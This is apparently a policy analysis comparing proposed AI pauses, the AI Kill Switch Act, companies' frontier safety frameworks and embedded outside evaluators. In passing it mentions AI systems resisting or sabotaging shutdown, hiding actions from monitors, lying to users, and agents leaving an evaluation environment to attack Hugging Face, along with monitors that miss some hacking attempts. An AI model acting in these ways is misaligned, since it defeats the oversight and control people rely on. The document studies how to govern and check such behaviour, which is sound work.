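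The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Some models already in use took more operations to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, so it could keep running R1 but couldn't train it again from scratch. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. They would also restrict research on AI algorithms for the second reason.

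The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Together, the members would find existing AI chips and monitor their use. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. A country that refused to cooperate could face sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt its work on superintelligence. Some people who signed the one-sentence statement would surely accept all of this, but others may not have expected a treaty to cover chips at a university.

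### The hardwired pause, step by step

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a *hardwired pause*, which would make training new frontier models physically impractical. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised the plan in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English. The plan relies on the difference between training a model and *inference*, running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The chips in today's largest data centres can do both. An *inference-only chip* restricts the operations that training needs, so even a large number of them would be of little use for training a new model.

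The plan has five main parts:

1. The United States and China agree to pause, each on condition that it can verify the other is pausing too.
2. Chip factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models.
3. Governments find and register the great majority of such chips already in use, and verify that nobody is training frontier models on them.
4. Factories make inference-only chips instead, perhaps ones that run only approved models.
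5. As the new chips become plentiful, owners retire the old ones. The halt lasts for perhaps ten years.

People could keep using existing models throughout. The researchers also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where scientists could use the old kind of chip for declared and transparent work.

Most proposals for a pause depend on watching developers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, for example, describes a plan to put American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, where they would have wide physical access and could read corporate messages and work logs. The inspectors would have to keep monitoring what people are doing, year after year. The hardwired pause would gradually move enforcement to the chip factories and their suppliers. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all of the most advanced machines for printing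 chips, and it depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Governments with authority over a handful of such companies could cut off the supply of new training chips without knowing what any AI developer was planning.

A hardwired pause would work much better for new chips than for old ones. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, concludes that tracking new chip production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold and distributed. Suitable inference-only chips also aren't ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that they were one to four years away, and warned that owners could probably repurpose some current inference chips for training without much effort. A hardwired pause would therefore need nearly as much monitoring in its first years as any other pause.

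Fithian thinks monitoring is feasible because cheating would require an enormous operation. He told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and that businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities to claim deductions. But better methods may reduce the number of chips needed. If they halved it every year, training a model like Astra after ten years would take about 98 of the same chips (100,000 ÷ 2¹⁰), which would be much easier to hide. A halt would presumably slow the discovery of such methods, and building something well beyond Astra would still take more chips. Even so, the researchers make the length of the pause depend partly on how fast training efficiency improves.

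The plan addresses the overhang objection. If factories stop making training chips and owners retire the old ones, chips won't accumulate for use when the pause ends. This is an advantage over a ten-year ban on training that lets chip production continue.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced AI development". The pause would not depend on a test or incident to begin, and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

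The sponsors' definition of superintelligence changed between early September and the bill's unveiling. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in early September, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" people "across most domains". Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity. A model that equals human professionals at law, accounting, translation and programming, but is worse than people at most other things, could well be superintelligence under the first wording but not under the second. Someone who endorsed the bill on 3 September might have endorsed a wider ban than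 the one Sanders and Casar unveiled.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also sets a lower threshold, banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models already lied to their users despite their developers' efforts to stop them. If that counts as deceiving humans, the ban may cover some existing models. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a supporter who wants only future models banned would need to know how the new department would interpret "deceive".

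Under the bill, violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the proposed ban, including the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz. He called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future", which leaves open whether he would want it lifted one day. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach", so he shouldn't be counted as a supporter.

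### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, concerns AI that is already in use. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In August, Lieu's office was still urging Congress to pass it that year.

The bill would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. Covered incidents include cases where an AI system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its actions from a monitor, or behaves in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage.

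The bill says the Secretary "may" issue an order, the same verb as in the organic farming rule, so the Secretary could also see an incident and do nothing. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their consent. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill applies to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. At the maximum rate, the smallest of them would lose a year's worth of that revenue in 25 days, while a company that earned $50 billion would lose about 15% of its daily revenue.

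The bill's listed actions include stopping inference, cutting off users and shutting the system down, but not halting the training of its successor. The list isn't exhaustive, so the Secretary could try to order other actions. Still, a supporter of the 2023 letter and a supporter of this bill could both demand that the government "shut it down", with the first meaning the training run and the second meaning the product.

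Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that the bill came out days after the Hugging Face attack. It is uncertain whether the Secretary could have ordered a shutdown in July even if the bill had already been law. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents began their attack during an evaluation. The Secretary could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that "other structured testing" has no such condition. If the agents ran on an unreleased model, the lawyers could also argue that the bill covers only systems a company makes available to outsiders.

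### What would end each pause?

A *release condition* is what must be true before a restriction is lifted. It works as a second trigger and needs its own decider, who can lift the restriction too early or too late. Two people can agree on when to stop and who should stop, but disagree about whether the stop should last six months or the rest of their lives.

| Proposal | Trigger | Decider | Obligation | Enforcement | Release condition |
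|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | A model more powerful than GPT-4 | Unstated | Stop training for at least six months | Government moratorium if labs don't act | Unstated |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Unstated | Don't develop it | Unstated | At least scientific consensus and public support |
| Draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, or restricted research | Coalition led by the US and China | Don't do it | Sanctions, visa bans, disruption | Superintelligence can be developed safely |
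| Hardwired pause | The US and China agree to pause | The two governments | Replace training chips with inference-only ones | Control of the chip supply | Perhaps ten years |
| Sanders–Casar pause | The bill becomes law | Congress | Stop developing advanced AI | Prison, corporate death penalty | New department has rules and reviews in place |
| Sanders–Casar ban | A system meets the definition | New department | Don't develop or deploy it; destroy it | Prison, corporate death penalty | None: permanent |
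| Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Obey an order, up to full shutdown | Up to $20 million a day | Unstated |

**A fixed term** is the easiest to certify, because its end depends only on the date. But, as with Amodei's waiting period, the term may end before safety research has made enough progress, and a government that wants to continue must persuade the others to renew. The pause can also become permanent. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed out that this happened with the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, which began as a temporary moratorium. A hardwired pause would probably end slowly in any case, since factories would need time to make training chips again.

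**Scientific consensus with public support** is much harder to certify. The 2025 statement, as quoted in the draft U.S. Senate bill, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe, and "strong public buy-in". No one has the job of declaring that either exists. Suppose 90% of 1,000 researchers at AI companies and 55% of 4,000 researchers elsewhere think superintelligence would be safe. That is 3,100 out of 5,000, or 62%. Whether this is a broad consensus depends on whose opinions count and how large a majority is enough, and people would be deciding both with billions of dollars at stake.

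The words "not lifted before" also mean that governments can't lift the prohibition unless both conditions are met, but don't have to lift it then. Scher and colleagues paraphrase the statement with "until", which suggests that the prohibition would end once both conditions were met. People could therefore sign the statement whether they expect the prohibition to end at that point or think governments may eventually reconsider it.

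**An official's order** is quick, and it is clear who issued it. The Kill Switch Act doesn't say when a shutdown order ends, so presumably the Secretary who issued it would withdraw it, unless a court intervened first. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the pause would last until the new department finished its rules, so the department would largely control when it ended. It could end the pause in a few months by rushing out weak rules, or prolong it by never finishing them. In its comparison of ways to slow AI, AI Futures Project warns that a system based on assessing risk is less robust to government malice or incompetence, because such assessments are subjective. That concern applies as much to ending a pause or shutdown as to starting one.

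A legislature can also keep the decision for itself. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to halt construction of new data centres until Congress enacts legislation "that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". If Congress passed that bill and later passed the superintelligence ban, somebody would have to decide whether the ban ended the halt on construction.

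### Which proposals could governments carry out together?

The 2023 letter, the draft treaty, the hardwired pause and the Sanders and Casar pause would apply as soon as the relevant people adopted them. Conditional pauses, coordinated pauses and shutdown orders under the Kill Switch Act would take effect only after some other event. The bans on superintelligence would be in force from the start but might affect nobody for some time.

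Most of these proposals are bans, so a company that stopped training today would comply with nearly all of them, including a conditional pause. But stopping now would defeat the purpose of a surgical pause, whose supporters want developers to keep training until their models are almost dangerous. Supporters of a total stop and of a surgical pause would therefore disagree about what developers should do now, even though they might want identical rules in a few years.

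The Kill Switch Act combines well with every kind of pause on training, because existing models would stay in use during the pause and could still cause harm. But under a hardwired pause, some inference-only chips would have a single approved model built into them, so an order to shut that model down would leave the chips with nothing to run. The bill says the Secretary should consider moving users to an earlier version of the model, but these chips couldn't run one. A Secretary might therefore hesitate to give an order that could idle whole data centres.

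The draft treaty and the hardwired pause could share a chip register, inspectors and the backing of the same two governments, but they might require different things after about ten years. If superintelligence still couldn't be developed safely, the treaty would require the halt to continue, while supporters of the fixed term could reasonably say that the term had ended. Negotiators could settle this at the start by making the ten-year term renewable, though they would have to decide whether one country could block a renewal.

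Unlike the hardwired pause, the Sanders and Casar pause doesn't wait for China. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while and that this might interest China in joining, but the full ten-year pause assumes that both countries take part. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. Somebody who accepts that estimate might support the hardwired pause but vote against the Sanders and Casar bill. Casar said he had met this objection, including from people in the tech industry. The two plans would also differ once the new department began approving development, because a company could have permission to train a frontier model but no chips to train it on.

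The two bills in Congress come closest to a direct conflict. When the Secretary issues an order under the Kill Switch Act, the company would have to preserve the *model weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, so investigators could work out what went wrong. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If both bills passed and a superintelligent system sabotaged its own shutdown, one law would require its developer to keep the weights and the other would require their destruction. Congress could easily fix this by requiring investigation first and destruction afterwards.

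## What do AI companies' own safety frameworks bind them to?

Several AI companies have already promised some form of conditional pause in their *frontier safety frameworks*. These are published documents that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

The frameworks usually make if-then commitments. If a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place, or else delay or stop. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, argued for such commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his main example, a company whose model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get it to do so. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still accept this rule, since someone who thinks it is thirty years away loses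 little by signing.

Companies had started making these commitments before Karnofsky's paper. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its responsible scaling policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to pause training temporarily "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". That wording includes a trigger and an obligation, but no decider and no consequence for continuing to train.

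At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company would choose for itself. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Six companies that had signed in Seoul, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, hadn't published one when researchers compared the frameworks.

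### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

That comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), covered twelve companies. It scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Discretionary wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers scored the companies first, and two others reviewed the scores.

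Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that no AI company was likely to meet yet. But a company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies had promised much less than their competitors had already put in writing. Some of the best promises came from companies well behind the frontier, which may not expect to have to keep them soon.

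The ranking also depends on what SaferAI, which produced it, chose to measure. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, because it also counted things such as published safety research. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third in its ranking. The scores for particular clauses are more useful here than the totals.

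Most triggers were vague. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds, and a typical threshold was "meaningful uplift" to an attacker, with no definition of how much help counts as meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself was more precise. It is met when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace is sustained for several months. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, the threshold would be a new generation every four weeks.

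Obligations were even vaguer. No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the maximum share of attempts to get around them that could succeed. On promises to stop development if safeguards fell short, four companies scored 50% and the other eight scored 25% or less. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for a pause, so a company could keep its promise without pausing.

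### Four pause clauses

The four companies that scored 50% were Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Anthropic has since replaced its clause, so its rows below come from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July.

| Developer and date | Trigger | Decider | Obligation: content | Obligation: force | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026: ahead of rivals | It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | Voluntary: "will" | Yearly outside review of procedure, no penalty |
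| Anthropic, July 2026: rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it is safe | The same two people | Delay until its own safety matches theirs | Voluntary: "will" | The same |
| OpenAI, April 2025, under revision | A model in development reaches the "Critical" level | Company leadership, though the board may reverse it | "Halt further development" | Voluntary: a firm promise | None identified |
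| Meta, 2025 | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and safeguards fail | A leadership team | Stop development | Voluntary: a firm promise | None identified |
| xAI, August 2025 | Risks are "material and unjustifiable" | Unclear | "Temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Voluntary: "may" | None identified |

Suppose each of the four companies is training a model that can break into well-defended corporate networks by itself. None has adequate safeguards ready, and a fifth company released an equally capable model last month.

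OpenAI would have to halt development until its safeguards were good enough. Meta could argue that its model doesn't *uniquely* enable anything, because the fifth company's model already does the same. xAI's clause would permit a shutdown but not require one. Anthropic would have no duty to delay either, because its policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that can automate AI research, and none of the policy's four capability thresholds covers cyberattacks. So of the four companies, only OpenAI would clearly have to stop. If the fifth company had never released its model, Meta would have to stop too, even though its own model would be no more dangerous.

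### When the "if" comes close

An if-then commitment is easiest to make when its condition is far from being met. Three companies changed the wording of their commitments around the time their models approached a threshold.

The clearest case is xAI. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. It also changed "would" to "may" in many places and replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues criticise xAI for not clearly justifying such changes. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that Grok 4's results were the reason.

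On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity, its highest threshold. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

OpenAI continued some Astra training despite the words "halt further development" in its *Preparedness Framework*. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, but continued other Astra training that already met the new standard. OpenAI could defend this with another passage of the framework, which requires safeguards that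 "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. On that reading, a training run may go ahead once the safeguards around it are good enough, and OpenAI judges when they are.

But OpenAI also did more than its clause required. It tightened security and monitoring 25 days before it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, when it could have used the need for better evidence as an excuse to wait.

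OpenAI's new monitoring procedure includes a much more exact if-then rule than the framework does, specifying a trigger, a decider, a deadline and what happens if the decider is unsure. If the monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

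OpenAI is revising its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated back to 2023. There is a reasonable case for rewriting rules that predate such models, but outsiders can infer little about what OpenAI will do from a promise it can rewrite when the promise starts to matter.

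### Why Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause

Anthropic made the most disputed change. Until February 2026, its policy was a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, in the words of the May 2025 version. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, removed the commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did.

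Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, not just one. It argued that if a careful company paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose the ability to research the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't arisen yet. Semafor reported an executive saying more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

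Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". If a company can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a strict commitment may make it pause unnecessarily or tempt it to interpret the evidence in its own favor.

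The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits Anthropic to delay development only in the two situations in the table, which leave a large gap. If competitors are close behind and even one of them is careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay. Suppose four competitors are about to have highly capable models, and each has an independent 70% chance of being able to show that its model is safe. The chance that all four can do so is about 24% (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), so the second commitment wouldn't apply about three times in four. The first wouldn't apply either, because Anthropic wouldn't be clearly ahead. Given Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic is probably in this gap most of the time.

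The trigger, at least, is fairly detailed. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally achieve a ninefold increase in a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better methods, so double the rate would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

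By September, Amodei thought that AI was drastically speeding up its own development. He and one other person at Anthropic decide whether that speedup amounts to a doubling.

Critics mainly objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such commitment from an AI company worthless. In a second post, he wrote that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. For example, someone who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to pause alone if necessary can't easily reverse that decision.

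The 2025 policy also had an exception. Stelling and colleagues found a clause under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Supporters who counted on an unconditional pause had therefore misread the policy even before the February change, which made the exception much broader.

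Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's extensive public reasoning with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which any company can do without a policy. But Anthropic has given up the duty to pause in most cases where pausing would make it fall behind its competitors.

### Should a promise depend on rivals?

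Other companies' promises also depend on what rivals do. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify deploying a model on the ground that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

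A company can defend such clauses in good faith. If the public can already buy access to a dangerous ability, withholding a second model with the same ability protects few people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. If careful companies fall behind, their careless competitors will build the most capable models.

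Some arguments also support discretion in general. Anthropic stopped committing itself to particular tests in 2024 because tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or signal danger much too early. Like Birch's chief executive, a company with discretion can also be stricter than any list requires. OpenAI tightened Astra's security before it was sure, and Anthropic's six-week delay in November was apparently voluntary.

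The objection to rival clauses is that they can lower everyone's standards together. Suppose two companies each allow themselves to release a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, because the added risk is small. If they take turns, the twelfth release is about three times as risky as the riskiest model at the start (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1), although each release is only 10% riskier than the last. A clause that lets a company match its rivals' risk but not exceed it is safer, because it can't start such a rise. But a single careless developer can still raise the risk that every company with the clause may take.

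The word "uniquely" could also let two companies avoid stopping if they finish equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can conclude that its own model isn't unique, even though it would have had to stop if the other model didn't exist.

Anthropic's policy adds checks when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report, and Anthropic must describe what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic must also make a significant effort to do so, though it need not delay a model in the meantime.

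These commitments require a company to know how careful its rivals are. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. A company that wants to continue can then give itself the benefit of the doubt. Shared standards applied by an outside assessor would make the comparison more reliable, but would also give the company less control over the decision.

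### The company decides, and mostly checks itself

The companies' frameworks agree most closely on the decider. Stelling and colleagues found that final authority typically rests with executives. OpenAI's framework, for example, makes its leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". Birch reads the pledge as naming the same kind of decider.

The companies differ more on who can overrule their executives. Only three of the twelve described any real board oversight of AI risk. At OpenAI, a board committee can review safety decisions, and the board may reverse them. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal safety advisers and overseen by the committee. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils with a role in safety decisions.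 The next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider can no longer tell from the document who decides.

The frameworks also share little enforcement beyond each company's own willingness to comply and concern for its reputation. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit, in which staff independent of the decision-makers check their work. G42 and Anthropic firmly committed to roughly yearly outside reviews of compliance, but Anthropic's reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were correct.

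Without outside checks, the public mostly learns about missed commitments when a company admits them or when outsiders can see the omission. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a *model card*, the document that usually describes a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some standard techniques out of others. It judged the risk to be minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but it also shows that a company can change a voluntary rule after breaking it.

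The twelve frameworks therefore have the same decider, the company's own leadership, and all began as voluntary commitments. They differ much more on the trigger and the obligation, which an if-then commitment is supposed to specify. A California law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a company that has promised only that it "may" pause can hardly violate that promise by continuing.

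## How far do supporters of outside evaluators agree?

A company that judges its own compliance is hard to trust, and outside evaluation is the obvious remedy. By the autumn of 2026, few AI safety measures had wider support. President Trump, the leaders of six large AI companies, hundreds of scientists and the evaluators themselves all endorsed some form of it. But in one form, the company hires an auditor who reports to its board, while in another, the findings go to an agency that can stop a training run.

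### Embedded evaluators

Amodei wanted companies to give employee-like access to outsiders called *embedded evaluators*. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any promise about pacing. Anthropic committed to it regardless of what its competitors did, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Altman promised to follow.

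Outside evaluators often had only a short time with a model before its launch. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with Astra, but SecureBio got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit the time it had. An evaluator who already works in the developer's offices can start much earlier.

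Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Barr (2025), speaking as a governor of the US Federal Reserve in *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, said these supervisors' statutory duties include finding weaknesses and addressing them before they threaten a bank's solvency. The supervisors work for the regulator, which can take enforcement action, and a bank can't replace a supervisor it dislikes. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

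### The White House accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Musk for xAI and Amodei. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

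1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. "An independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

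The third layer is a weaker requirement than it may seem, because the auditor judges the company's controls by what the company intended them to do. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch 60% of a model's attempts to break into other computers, and it catches 60%. The auditor could approve the monitor because it works as intended, even though 40% of the attempts get through.

The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and it doesn't mention employee-like access or publication. Amodei wrote in November that the accord had advocated "similar steps" to his own, but a company could satisfy the accord's wording with an auditor who visits for one week a year.

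Trump called the accord "morally binding", and there is some truth to that. The executives signed in person and wrote that their companies were committed to the measures whether or not a law required them. A company that dropped its auditor would look bad and might annoy a president whose goodwill it needs. But this pressure works only if people outside the company learn of the breach. The auditor's findings go to a board committee and nobody has to publish them, so a company could shelve a damning report without its customers or the White House finding out.

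In Ostrom's terms, the accord is a norm because it has no "or else", meaning a stated penalty for noncompliance. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) likewise describes it as voluntary. According to the accord, over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. Executives who want legislation and executives who hope to avoid it could both accept that wording.

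### Who chooses and pays

So far each company has picked its own evaluators, which matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose one competent firm raises a serious concern in eight out of ten reviews, and another, equally competent but less easily alarmed, does so in three. A company that can choose will be tempted to pick the second. If it did, it would face a serious concern 30% of the time, compared with 55% if a public body picked one of the two at random for each review.

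Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should be embedded in a company with which they have other significant business. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators, which include financial and operational independence from the company under review. It is hard to see how Accenture meets that condition while promoting Anthropic's products to businesses.

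OpenAI's four assessors include Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

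METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that takes no payment from AI companies. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of computing power give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship" with the companies, and that some staff on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the industry. A public fund that collected money from the companies and paid the evaluators would deal with Accenture's problem but not with METR's personal ties. Banning all such ties might leave nobody competent to do the work.

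Governments can also narrow the choice of outside evaluator. Until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

### What the evaluator may see

On 15 October Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models are off limits.

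Anthropic withholds architecture details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. That exception could matter for Brockman's worry that future models will do more of their computation without writing it down. How far a model can do so depends partly on its architecture, so a detail withheld as a trade secret could also be a warning sign.

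OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months looking for signs that models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

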